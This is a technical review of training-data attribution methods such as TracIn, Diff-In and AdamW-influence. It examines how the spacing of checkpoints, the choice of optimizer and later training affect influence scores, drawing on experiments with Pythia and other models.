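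The gradient-based predictions often had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale, which Guu and colleagues attributed to optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor. They therefore multiplied each predicted curve by the factor that brought it closest to the actual curve. A real user wouldn't have the actual curve in advance, so their errors would be higher than those in the table. The rank correlations don't reveal errors of scale. They compare the final losses of different test examples, so they don't test how TracIn ranks the training examples for a single test example.

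The last row of the table shows a problem that remains even with perfect measurements of each loss change. Suppose two training examples each halve the test loss, which starts at 100. Whichever comes first lowers it by 50, and the other lowers it by 25. An additive score assigns each example a fixed amount, so it can't predict how each example's effect changes with the order. Guu and colleagues instead model each example's effect as multiplying the current loss by one number and adding another.

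They repeated the comparison in five settings that updated all the model's parameters. Rank correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for the additive version, which still used actual loss changes, and from 0.38 to 0.81 for the order-dependent version. Denser checkpoints can't fix this weakness of additive scores. The weakness matters more for choosing data for a future run than for describing a past one.

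### Varying the number of sampled steps

Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, tested how many points along a training run their own method needs. The method, Diff-In, estimates how removing an example would change the parameters at each step and then how those changes would affect the loss. It needs products of a gradient $G$ with the matrix of second derivatives $H$, which describes the curvature of the loss. Calculating $H$ would be too expensive, so Diff-In moves the parameters slightly along $G$ and measures how the loss gradient changes:

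$$HG\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(w+\varepsilon G)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(w)}{\varepsilon}$$

Like TracInCP, Diff-In adds up estimates from a few saved checkpoints. Tan and colleagues varied the number of checkpoints from three to 50 in two tasks. In the first, they corrupted 20% of the answers in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the result, and tried to find the wrong answers. In the second, they selected 10% of a collection of 12 million captioned images, trained a model on the selection, and measured how well it classified images without further training.

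| Sampled steps | Corrupted answers in the top 30% of the ranking | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.9% | 24.3% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 25.9% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 26.1% |
| 50 | 92.2% | 26.5% |

Tan and colleagues recommend using at most five steps, since more add computing time for little gain. This is reasonable advice for these tasks. For the maths problems, nearly as many corrupted answers were found with three steps as with 50. Image classification improved by 1.5 percentage points between three and five steps, then by 0.7 between five and 50. Three other measures for the image model rose by 1.2 to 3.2 points from three steps to five, and by at most 0.6 after that.

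The plateau doesn't show that five steps give an accurate influence estimate. Tan and colleagues didn't compare the scores with a sum over every step, and performance on a task can stop improving while the scores are still changing. This is especially likely in the maths test, which uses self-influence to separate corrupted answers from correct ones. Any score that ranks most of the corrupted answers near the top will do well, even if their exact order is wrong.

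On the maths problems, changing the formula mattered far more than adding steps. TracIn found 84.5% of the corrupted answers, while Diff-In with five steps found 92.2% at the same cutoff. On the image task, the two changes had effects closer in size. TracIn reached 24.7%, slightly above Diff-In with three steps and 1.1 points below Diff-In with five. Diff-In with only the final checkpoint reached 24.3% and took about a fifth as much computing time as the five-step version.

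Tan and colleagues compared their Diff-In scores with the results of retraining. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-100 for 20 epochs, took the 30 examples with the highest scores, and retrained the model without each one in turn. Diff-In's estimates from five checkpoints had a Pearson correlation with the changes measured by retraining of 0.752 for gradient descent and 0.727 for Adam. Testing only the top 30 examples makes the effects easier to measure, but it doesn't show how well the method ranks typical examples.

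Tan and colleagues also list a correlation of 0.665 for SGD-Influence, an earlier method that follows every training step. This would suggest that a better formula using five checkpoints can beat a worse one using every step. However, they say in the text that SGD-Influence was too slow for them to use, so it is unclear how they obtained this figure.

### Predicting the loss change between checkpoints

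A more direct test of sparse checkpoints is to ask whether the gradient at one checkpoint predicts the loss at the next. Kokhlikyan, Chaudhuri and Mahloujifar (2025), in *Z0-Inf*, compared the two sides of this approximation for consecutive checkpoints:

$$\ell(w_{i+1},z')-\ell(w_i,z')\approx\nabla\ell(w_i,z')\cdot(w_{i+1}-w_i)$$

The rank correlation between the actual and predicted changes was lower for larger models. The models ranged from a linear classifier to Llama 3.1 8B. They also differed in architecture, data and training settings, so the decline may not be due to size alone. The test needs only two checkpoints and a test gradient, and anyone can repeat it on released models such as Pythia.

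The test measures how well one gradient predicts the loss over a whole interval, which is different from the error in either TracIn sum. The dense sum recalculates the test gradient at every step, so it can be accurate even when that prediction is poor. The checkpoint sum has an additional error because it also takes the training gradients from a checkpoint. The test does not capture this error because it uses the actual movement of the parameters, which already includes every change in the training gradients.

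In the one-parameter model with $\eta a=0.01$, the test loss falls by 0.433 over the first 100 steps, in the units used earlier. Multiplying the initial gradient by the actual parameter movement predicts a drop of 0.634, which is 46% too large. The earlier-checkpoint sum gives 1.00, more than twice the actual drop, and the dense sum gives 0.435. This test can therefore be too lenient for a checkpoint sum, and passing it would not establish that the influence scores are accurate.

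Kokhlikyan and colleagues respond to the poor match by replacing the gradient with a finite difference of the loss. Write $\Delta w$ for the movement of the parameters between two checkpoints and $\Delta\ell(z)$ for the change in an example's loss. Their substitute for the gradient is:

$$\tilde g(z)=\frac{\Delta\ell(z)}{\|\Delta w\|^2}\,\Delta w$$

By construction, this vector predicts the loss change between the two checkpoints exactly. The exact match is therefore no evidence that it describes the influence of individual training examples. Taking the dot product for a training example and a test example gives:

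$$\tilde g(z)\cdot\tilde g(z')=\frac{\Delta\ell(z)\,\Delta\ell(z')}{\|\Delta w\|^2}$$

The score is positive whenever both losses fall or both rise. If the losses on a recipe and a legal contract each fall by 0.1, the pair gets the same score as two nearly identical recipes whose losses each fall by 0.1. Because the loss on most text falls early in pretraining, almost every pair would get a positive score. Kokhlikyan and colleagues average the substitute gradients over the four nearest checkpoints. This adds some information about other directions, but a true gradient has a separate component for every parameter.

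The method is fast because it needs only losses and checkpoints. For self-influence, Kokhlikyan and colleagues simplify it further by using the variance of an example's loss across checkpoints.

They evaluated both versions by retraining each model 100 times on a random 70% of its data. About 70 runs include any given example and 30 leave it out, so the difference between the two groups' average losses estimates the effect of including it. This takes far fewer runs than retraining without each example in turn.

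For self-influence in the fine-tuned Llama models, the loss-based scores agreed with retraining better than TracIn did. LoGra, which approximates influence functions using compressed gradients, barely correlated with retraining. On the smaller image models and the linear classifier, the loss-based and gradient-based methods performed about equally well. Loss variance probably works well because an example that the model can learn only by memorizing shows a large drop in loss when the model memorizes it.

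Agreement with retraining was much lower for the influence of one example on another. Finite differences did better than TracIn on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and Dolly (instructions and responses), but slightly worse on GSM8K. Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the retraining estimates. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues split the 100 runs into two halves, the estimates from the two halves also agreed less well with each other.

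The experiment by Kokhlikyan and colleagues is a limited test of TracIn. They used only last-layer gradients, because calculating gradients for all parameters would have taken too much compute, and they took the language-model checkpoints from only the first 10 to 15 epochs. Adjusting TracIn for Adam made little or no difference here. That is weak evidence against the adjustment elsewhere, since the last layer leaves out most of the parameters whose relative weights Adam changes.

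A further comparison used the linear datamodelling score, which measures how well the summed influences of the examples in a random subset predict the performance of a model trained on that subset. A perfect ranking of the subsets scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. On GSM8K, TracIn scored 0.0003 and finite differences 0.009. On CIFAR-10, they scored 0.020 and 0.021. Kokhlikyan and colleagues call the measure noisy and report that the results generally lack statistical significance. Tan and colleagues report 0.187 for TracIn on CIFAR-100 after training with gradient descent, about nine times the CIFAR-10 figure, so differences of 0.01 or less between methods are too small to support a ranking.

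## Measurements on Pythia and other released runs

The small-model experiments don't show how much error Pythia's 1,000-step intervals cause. The closest available answer is in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, for which Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues retrained three intervals of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and saved the parameters at every step. They compared influence scores from those parameters with scores from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The correlation was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late. Their scores measure progress towards the model's final parameters rather than a drop in test loss, so the result is only indirect evidence about TracIn.

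### Progress towards the final parameters

Nishida and colleagues chose this target because no single test set represents everything a language model learns. They define the influence of a minibatch $B_t$ as the reduction in squared distance to the final parameters, $w_T$:

$$\text{Cont}(B_t)=\|w_T-w_t\|^2-\|w_T-w_{t+1}\|^2$$

This works for any optimizer. Dividing it among the examples requires a further assumption, that the run used plain gradient descent. Example $z$ then supplies $u_t(z)=-\eta_t\,g_t(z)$ of the update $\Delta_t=w_{t+1}-w_t$ (leaving out the constant factor $1/b$), and its score is:

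$$\text{Cont}(z)=u_t(z)\cdot\big[2(w_T-w_t)-\Delta_t\big]$$

Suppose a model's only parameter is at 0 and will end training at 10. In one step, example A pushes it up by 3 and example B pushes it down by 1, so it moves to 2. The squared distance to the endpoint falls from 100 to 64. The bracket equals 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, and multiplying each example's push by it gives A a score of 54 and B a score of −18, which add up to the drop of 36.

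The score is what TracIn would give if the test loss were the squared distance to the final parameters. Substituting the gradient of that loss, $-2(w_T-w_t)$, into TracIn's first-order formula gives the first term in the bracket. The second term corrects for curvature. Because squared distance is quadratic, this correction is exact, and the score has no first-order error under the plain-gradient assumption.

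To score an example from released checkpoints, Nishida and colleagues use the checkpoint before its interval, $w_c$, and the one after, $w_{c'}$:

$$\text{Cont}(z)\approx u_c(z)\cdot\big[2(w_T-w_c)-(w_{c'}-w_c)\big]$$

Here $u_c(z)$ combines the gradient at the earlier checkpoint with the learning rate at the step that used the example. The formula uses the movement over the whole interval where the exact one uses a single update, a difference of up to a factor of 1,000. This substitution still has a sensible geometric interpretation. The exact bracket is twice the vector from the midpoint of the step to $w_T$, and the approximate bracket is twice the vector from the midpoint of the two checkpoints to $w_T$. The formula thus treats the interval as one large step and measures every example's progress from the midpoint of that step.

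Like the own-interval score, this method scores each sequence only in the interval in which the model trained on it. Nishida and colleagues sampled 1,000 training sequences from each interval, about 0.1% of the data. They did this for 18 Pythia and PolyPythias runs: six deduplicated models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 12 runs with different random seeds at 160 or 410 million parameters. They skipped seed 2 because the release lacked its data order.

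In the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked around step 40,000. For most of the first 70,000 steps, under 1% of the sampled sequences moved the model away from its final parameters, but 8–10% did near the end. Literary texts were relatively more prominent among the high-scoring sequences early on, and scientific and technical texts became more prominent later. The details varied with model size, and no single pattern in the top-scoring domains held across all six sizes.

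### Comparison with scores from every step

Nishida and colleagues tested the approximation on the deduplicated 70-million-parameter model. At each step of the three retrained intervals, they sampled 100 sequences from the minibatch and scored them both ways, which gives about 100,000 pairs of scores per interval.

| Interval | Average learning rate, as a share of the peak | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation | Expected overlap of the top 5% |
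|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 94% | 0.622 | 0.592 | 33% |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 99% | 0.808 | 0.811 | 50% |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 29% | 0.950 | 0.947 | 74% |

The learning rates follow from the published schedule. The last column uses the Pearson correlations to calculate what share of the top-scoring 5% the two methods would have in common if the scores followed a normal distribution. In the early interval, about two-thirds of the sequences in the approximate top 5% would not belong there. Even at a correlation of 0.95, about a quarter would not.

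These errors matter most for identifying individual training texts. Nishida and colleagues mainly report averages and the mix of domains among the highest- and lowest-scoring texts. Errors in individual scores can partly cancel out in such statistics, unless the checkpoint gradients are systematically worse for some kinds of text. Their findings about early training need the most caution because the approximation is weakest there.

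The correlations measure spacing error and little else, because both sets of scores assume plain gradient descent. Under Adam, even the scores computed at every step don't give each example's true share of the movement, as Nishida and colleagues acknowledge. The correlations would probably be lower if the scores were compared with the exact shares.

### Learning rate and training stage

Nishida and colleagues attribute the rise in agreement to smaller parameter changes between checkpoints later in training. The learning rate can't explain the first part of the rise, from 0.622 to 0.808, because its average was about 6% higher in the middle interval than in the early one. Either successive steps cancelled each other more by step 10,000, so that the parameters stayed closer to the checkpoint, or the gradients had become less sensitive to changes in the parameters. Either would be an effect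 of the training stage and would fit the image-classifier experiments by Fort and colleagues, in which the kernel changed fastest at the start.

The second part of the rise, from 0.808 to 0.950, is harder to interpret because the learning rate fell by a factor of about 3.5 while training moved to a later stage. Suppose the shortfall from a perfect correlation is proportional to the distance the parameters move, and this distance is proportional to the learning rate. The lower rate alone would then raise the correlation to about 0.945, almost the measured value. If the shortfall instead grows with the square of the distance, the lower rate alone would raise the correlation to 0.984, and something about the later stage must have made the approximation worse. The three published correlations are not enough to tell which case holds.

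The late interval also differs in that the model had already trained on its text once. Biderman and colleagues give 207 billion tokens for the deduplicated Pile, which puts the start of the second pass around step 98,700. A model this small probably remembers little of any one sequence after so many steps, but the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from the first pass.

The saved parameters from the middle interval could help separate the effect of learning rate from that of training stage without further training. The learning rates in its first 290 steps sum to about the same as those in the whole late interval. If the correlation for sequences used in those 290 steps were close to 0.95, the learning rate would be enough to explain the second rise. A much lower correlation would point to the training stage. A stronger test would be to continue training from step 10,000 at 29% of the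 peak rate and measure how quickly the scores go out of date.

Breaking down the correlations by the number of steps since the checkpoint would also measure the effect of spacing directly. Each published figure combines sequences used immediately after the checkpoint with others used almost 1,000 steps later, so a researcher can't tell from it how much a checkpoint every 500 or 100 steps would help.

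### How far the result carries over to TracIn

TracIn probably has more spacing error than these scores, because both of its gradients change between checkpoints. In the distance-based score, only the training gradient depends on the loss surface. A vector pointing towards the final parameters replaces the test gradient, and it hardly changes between checkpoints while the model is still far from those parameters.

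As a rough estimate, if the test gradient changed as quickly as the training gradient, and each changed in random directions, the correlations for TracIn would be about the squares of the published ones, or 0.39, 0.65 and 0.90. Gradients in a real model share directions, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, a correlation of 0.95 for the distance-based score does not guarantee 0.95 for TracIn.

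The effect of model size on spacing error is unclear. Even at step 100,000, the 70-million-parameter model's learning rate was about 0.00029, above the peak for every Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters or more. If higher learning rates cause more spacing error, larger models may have less of it. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that in larger models, a gradient at one checkpoint was a worse predictor of the loss at the next.

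Nishida and colleagues also calculated TracIn-style scores for the deduplicated 1.4-billion-parameter model. For each training sequence, they took the dot product of its gradient and the average gradient of 1,000 held-out texts from one of four domains. They computed both gradients at the checkpoint just before the interval containing the sequence. They did not check these scores against scores computed with checkpoints from every step.

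The results depended heavily on the held-out domain. Early in training, the highest-scoring sequences were disproportionately from that domain, especially when it was science, but this pattern weakened later. The scores didn't consistently reproduce the shift from literary to technical text. The two measures can therefore differ on which data mattered, even with the same checkpoints and training sequences.

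The distance-based score also depends on which parameters count as final. When the endpoint was moved from step 143,000 to step 140,000, the average rank correlation with the original scores was 0.997 over five intervals. The average was 0.566 with the endpoint at step 120,000, −0.174 at step 70,000 and −0.554 at step 30,000.

The negative values probably arise because some of the five intervals come after the earlier endpoints. For those intervals, "progress" means returning to parameters the model had already left, which should roughly reverse the ranking. If every interval before the endpoint kept its ranking and every later one reversed it, the averages would be 0.6, −0.2 and −0.6, close to the reported ones. The choice of endpoint can still matter a good deal for an interval that precedes it. With step 30,000 as the endpoint, the top 5% overlapped by only 6.4% on average across the five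 intervals, so the overlap in the one earlier interval was at most 32%.

*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* also uses the difference between neighbouring checkpoints in place of individual updates, across five PolyPythias runs with seed 3. This difference captures the net movement over up to 1,000 steps but omits movements that cancelled out within that interval. Nishida and colleagues, citing the developers of PolyPythias, describe one of the five runs, the 410-million-parameter one, as anomalous because learning failed. Results that depend on that run may not reflect normal training.

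### Sign flips and peaks

A correlation over a whole interval can hide sudden changes that affect only some kinds of text. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues look for such changes. They predict that the influence of one example on another can change sign or peak sharply when the model moves from one stage of learning to the next.

They measure influence at a checkpoint by adding random noise to the parameters while following the training gradient, with a pull that keeps the parameters near the checkpoint. They record the losses on two examples as the parameters wander. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, training more on one example should help with the other. This measure is called the Bayesian influence function:

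$$\text{BIF}(z,z')=-\text{Cov}\big(\ell(w,z),\,\ell(w,z')\big)$$

Because of the minus sign, a negative value means helpful influence, the reverse of TracIn's convention. For small movements that are equally likely in every direction, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each parameter, the covariance is about $\sigma^2$ times the gradient product $g(z)\cdot g(z')$. For larger or uneven movements, it also depends on the curvature of the loss surface, so when this measure changes sign, TracIn's score is likely but not certain to change sign too.

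The clearest flips come from a toy network that learns the features of eight plants and animals. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then similar species from each other. Training on a dog helps with a sparrow while the network is learning what animals have in common, but hurts once it starts to distinguish mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern.

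For language models, Lee, Smith and colleagues first used the released checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They divided tokens into classes, such as opening and closing brackets, and averaged the influence between classes. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but the relationship soon reversed. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text began to change around step 128, grew stronger until about step 30,000, and then weakened.

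The released checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow the second pattern in detail. In this period the model develops induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that whatever token followed it then will follow it again. The researchers therefore trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The influence between repeated tokens rose suddenly and peaked as the induction heads formed, while the influence between non-repeated tokens stayed low. The new model used a different data order and different hardware, so it shows how such a transition can look but not when it happened in the original run.

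To test whether the timing had real effects, Lee, Smith and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model with the loss on repeated-pattern tokens multiplied by four during a single 500-step window, then compared it with an otherwise identical model. The extra weight delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in the earliest windows, made little difference in the window from step 2,000 to step 2,500, and sped up their formation in windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000. They report one run per window, so small differences between windows could be noise. The contrast between early and late windows is better evidence that the same kind of data can hurt at one time and help a few thousand steps later.

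### What a 1,000-step interval can miss

If a gradient product changes sign partway through a checkpoint interval, a score computed at either end of the interval has the wrong sign for every sequence used on the other side of the change. If the change is equally likely at any step, an average of half the interval's 1,024,000 sequences get the wrong sign. If the product also jumps between equal positive and negative values, weighting the two checkpoints by how close they are to the step that used each sequence reduces the average to a quarter.

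A narrow peak causes a different error. Suppose a gradient product is normally 1, but rises steadily to 10 and falls back within 400 steps. Its average over a 1,000-step interval containing the peak is 2.8. A grid with 1,000-step spacing has a 60% chance of missing the peak, in which case the checkpoint sum uses 1. If a checkpoint falls at the top of the peak, the sum uses 10. The estimate is correct when averaged over all possible grid positions, but each run uses only one. Checkpoints every 100 steps would recover the correct average.

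It is still unclear how often real gradient products change this quickly. The reversal for brackets was visible at Pythia's released checkpoints, and the effect of the extra weight took a few thousand steps to reverse. Checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart would capture changes this slow but show only roughly when they happened. The flips in the language-model experiments also appear in averages over classes of tokens. A 2,048-token sequence contains many classes, whose changes may partly cancel, so its score may change more smoothly.

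Lee, Smith and colleagues also point out that if a text helps early in training and hurts later, the positive and negative terms in a sum over many checkpoints can cancel, leaving a score near zero for a text that mattered at both stages. Adding checkpoints wouldn't help, because the cancellation comes from summing over the whole run. The own-interval score avoids most of this cancellation. A researcher who wants to sum over all checkpoints can report separate totals for different stages.

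### Replaying an interval

Replay removes the guesswork about what happened between two checkpoints. Besides the parameters, it needs the Adam moments, the recorded minibatches and the original learning rates. The cost for one interval follows from the training times that Biderman and colleagues report for Nvidia A100 processors (GPUs), divided by 143:

| Pythia model | GPU-hours for the whole run | GPU-hours for 1,000 steps | Storage for every state in 1,000 steps |
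|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 510 | 3.6 | 0.14 TB |
| 410 million | 2,540 | 18 | 0.8 TB |
| 1 billion | 4,830 | 34 | 2.0 TB |
| 2.8 billion | 14,240 | 100 | 5.6 TB |
| 12 billion | 72,300 | 506 | 24 TB |

The storage column counts only the parameters, at two bytes each, and doesn't apply if the researcher computes the scores during the replay. A replay that scores one known sequence can stop at the step that used it, which takes half as long on average.

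Scoring every sequence in an interval takes little more computing with a replay than with a checkpoint. Computing a gradient at one checkpoint for each of the 1,024,000 sequences takes about as much work as the 1,000 training steps. With the same amount of computing, a replay gives each sequence's gradient at the step where the model trained on it, provided that the software can separate the contribution of each sequence. A test sequence adds about a thousandth to the computing for each step. Checkpoint scoring takes far less computing than a replay only for a sample of the sequences. The 1,000 sequences that Nishida and colleagues scored in each interval take about as much computing as a single training step.

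Nishida and colleagues' test replays three intervals of training. Biderman and colleagues had already replayed longer stretches to study gender bias. They resumed four deduplicated Pythia models about 10,000 steps before the end of training, using the saved optimizer states and the original data order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also did this for the last 30,000 steps. The swap reduced measured gender bias. These experiments show that resuming a Pythia run is practical, at least with access to the optimizer states, but they don't test whether a replay on unchanged text would end at the released parameters.

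*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports that restarts left pieces of the Pythia-1B training log overlapping by 49 steps, and that the losses in the overlaps differ by at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a rounding error. EleutherAI's system may have repeated those steps exactly after a restart, which would be encouraging for replay on the same hardware. Alternatively, the overlapping pieces may contain copies of the same records.

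Anyone replaying an interval can check the result against the next released checkpoint. The distance between the replayed and released parameters should be small compared with the distance the parameters moved during the interval. Each replay starts from a released checkpoint, so small differences can grow for at most 1,000 steps. This also lets several machines replay different intervals at once.

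Newer attribution methods that follow an example's effect through later training also use replay. *GUILD* (2026), a method for collecting data for systems that learn by copying demonstrations, uses Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm to rebuild the models between a few saved checkpoints, which requires less storage but more computation.

Someone training a new model can avoid part of the problem by recording gradients as they are computed. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a system that saves a compressed copy of each example's gradient during the training step, instead of making another pass over the data afterwards. For a run the size of Pythia, storing 1,000 two-byte numbers per sequence would take about 290 gigabytes. These records would remove spacing error from the training gradients. A test example chosen after training would still need its own gradient at the same steps, which can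 be computed only if someone saved the model's parameters at those steps or replays the run.

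## Tests against retraining

Replaying an interval or recording gradients during training can supply everything needed to compute the dense sum. The sum still doesn't predict what would have happened if the run had skipped an example, because later steps may amplify or erase that example's effect.

The one-parameter model shows how large the difference can be. Each step multiplies $w$ by 0.99. If training lasts 100 steps, skipping any one of them leaves only 99 multiplications and raises the final loss by 0.00136 (in the units used earlier). The dense sum assigns 0.00137 to the last step, which is nearly right, but 0.01 to the first, which is over seven times too much. A run that skips the first step has larger gradients afterwards, so its remaining steps reduce the loss more and offset most of the effect of the skipped step.

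The effects of removing each of the 100 steps add up to 0.136, less than a third of the actual drop in loss of 0.433. The dense sum nearly matches the actual drop. So in this model, no single set of scores can both divide up the drop in loss and predict the effect of removing each step.

### Following an effect to the end of the run

In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) derived a formula that tracks the effect of removing a training example through every later step. Suppose the run used $z$ only at step $s$. Without $z$, the parameters after that step would differ by $\frac{\eta_s}{b}g_s(z)$. Both runs then use the same minibatches but start each step from slightly different parameters, so their gradients differ too.

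Let $H_t$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the minibatch loss at step $t$. A small parameter difference $\delta$ changes the minibatch gradient by about $H_t\delta$, so the step turns $\delta$ into $(I-\eta_tH_t)\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeating this for every remaining step, and multiplying by the final test gradient, gives the change in the final test loss:

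$$\text{Removal}(z,z')\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\;g_T(z')^\top(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\;g_s(z)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ would raise the loss on $z'$, so the sign matches TracIn's. In a direction with curvature $h$, each factor multiplies the effect by $1-\eta h$. Over 1,000 steps, the effect shrinks to 37% of its original size if $\eta h$ stays at 0.001 and grows 2.7-fold if $\eta h$ stays at −0.001.

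TracIn's term for the same step is $\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,g_s(z')\cdot g_s(z)$. Both formulas multiply the same training gradient by a vector that describes the test example. In the removal formula, that vector is the gradient of the *final* test loss with respect to the parameters just after step $s$, obtained by combining the final test gradient with the chain of factors. TracIn instead uses the gradient of the *current* test loss. Saving more checkpoints improves the estimate of that current gradient but does not add the chain of factors that TracIn omits.

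In the one-parameter model, the removal formula gives 0.00135 for every step, very close to the true 0.00136.

To use the formula, Hara and colleagues save the parameters, learning rate and minibatch at every step. They work backwards from the last step, multiplying the test gradient by one factor at a time. They compute the product of $H_t$ and a vector directly, without building $H_t$. One pass back through the saved steps is enough to score every training example for a given test example.

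The removal formula requires far more steps of a released run than TracIn does. For a sequence that a Pythia run used at step 10,100, a TracIn user has to replay 100 steps from the previous checkpoint. The removal formula also requires the 132,900 steps that follow.

Hara and colleagues tested the estimator on random samples of 200 training examples, retraining without each example in turn. They compared the estimated and retrained rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For logistic regression, tau averaged between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For networks with two layers of eight units, it averaged 0.75 on census records but only 0.45 on newsgroup posts and on handwritten digits. Influence functions did worse in all six comparisons.

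The networks' lower scores come from treating the path of the parameters as linear. Hara and colleagues kept every step and trained with plain gradient descent, which rules out spacing error and optimizer mismatch. Their reference values also used the final test gradient, so curvature in the test loss played no part. The error affected the extremes of the ranking as well. For the newsgroup network, the average overlap between the estimated and true sets of the 20 most influential examples was equivalent to about eight shared examples.

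Their theory guarantees little about longer runs. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for these the error bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of training steps, even when longer runs use a smaller learning rate.

Hara and colleagues also tried a shortcut that retraces only the last of 20 epochs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the examples it flagged as harmful improved the classifiers about as much as removing those flagged by the full method. However, the main test removed the flagged examples only during the last epoch of retraining, which favours the shortcut. A language model trained for one pass has no last epoch in which every text appears again.

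### The additivity objection

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, object that TracIn treats training as a sum of independent steps. Suppose that someone changes the training loss at just one step. In TracIn's account, only that step's term changes, although every later step now starts from different parameters. With $\delta_t$ as the difference between the two runs at step $t$, their corrected expression for removing $z$ at step $s$ becomes:

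$$\delta_T\approx\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,g_s(z)-\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\eta_tH_t\,\delta_t$$

This is Hara and colleagues' rule, written as a sum instead of a product. Schioppa and colleagues interpret TracIn as keeping the first term and dropping the rest.

They also question whether the corrected formula helps for long. They prove that the difference between two runs grows at most exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, then test whether real runs approach this bound. Starting from partly trained models, they give 16 training examples extra weight and keep the order of the data fixed. The models are the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, and a ResNet image classifier.

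In both cases, the parameters of the two runs moved apart exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. The fitted rates ranged from 30 to 130 per unit of summed step size. At a rate of 30, the difference grows 20-fold by the time the step sizes add up to 0.1. A linear formula can't stay accurate once the difference is large.

In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues tested TracIn and influence-function scores computed at one checkpoint. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time and continued training. For BERT, after a few steps, the scores predicted the loss changes well, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, the correlation started lower and declined steadily.

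The scores used gradients from only the starting checkpoint, so some of the decline may be due to outdated gradients. Recomputing the gradients at later checkpoints and summing the scores might have worked better. Applying Adam's preconditioner to the BERT scores made the predictions worse, so a better one-step formula does not necessarily improve predictions many steps later.

One defense of TracIn is that it only records the loss changes that occurred during training, and later steps can't make that record false. If a recipe lowers the test loss by 1 and some legal texts later raise it by 1, TracIn gives the recipe a score of +1 and the legal texts −1. Retraining without the recipe might leave the final model unchanged. Both results are correct, but only the retraining result helps someone decide which training data to delete.

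This reply works for anyone studying the course of training, but it doesn't justify using TracIn scores to predict the effect of deleting data or to explain how a text still affects the finished model. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that even a corrected influence score can only predict the effects of a limited amount of further training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for it. They suggest using the scores to fix a wrong prediction by taking up to 50 fine-tuning steps on influential examples. This worked much better than fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples for BERT, but only slightly better for the ResNet.

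### Carrying a change through Adam

Deng and colleagues measured removal effects directly, using trajectory-specific leave-one-out (TSLOO). They treat errors in the recorded minibatches, data order and learning-rate schedule as easy to fix, because the training log contains the right values. The optimizer is harder to account for, because removing an example under AdamW changes both moments as well as the parameters, while under plain gradient descent it changes only the parameters. The changed moments affect later updates even if every later minibatch is identical.

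Their AdamW-influence method follows all three changes. Write $\delta$ for the change caused by removing $z$ at step $s$. Leaving out the correction for the start of training, the moments first change by:

$$\delta m_s=-(1-\beta_1)\,\frac{g_s(z)}{b},\qquad \delta v_s=-2(1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_s\,\frac{g_s(z)}{b}$$

The products are taken separately for each parameter. At every step, including step $s$, the changes in the moments then alter the parameters:

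$$\delta w_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta w_t-\eta_t\left[\frac{\delta m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}-\frac{m_t\,\delta v_t}{2\sqrt{v_t}\,(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right]$$

The first fraction in the bracket is the effect through momentum, and the second is the effect through the size of Adam's steps. Different parameters also produce different gradients at the next step, which change the moments again:

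$$\delta m_t=\beta_1\,\delta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)H_t\,\delta w_t,\qquad \delta v_t=\beta_2\,\delta v_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,\bar g_t\,(H_t\,\delta w_t)$$

The score is the dot product of the final test gradient and $\delta w_T$. The one-step Adam formula includes only the effect through momentum and omits later changes in the gradients.

AdamW-influence needs about three times the memory and computation of the plain-gradient version, since it tracks three numbers for each parameter instead of one. To make this practical, Deng and colleagues approximate $H_t$ using the gradients of individual examples. For all but the smallest model, they also compute influence on only a random subset of the parameters, averaging over ten subsets for the language models.

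The table gives rank correlations with TSLOO for networks trained with AdamW. The number of updates follows from the dataset and batch sizes. The plain-gradient formula is a version of Hara and colleagues' formula, so it already accounts for later training.

| Model | Updates | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain-gradient formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small MNIST network | 78 | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
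| Small MNIST network | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional MNIST network | 78 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional MNIST network | 78 | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, 128-token texts | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
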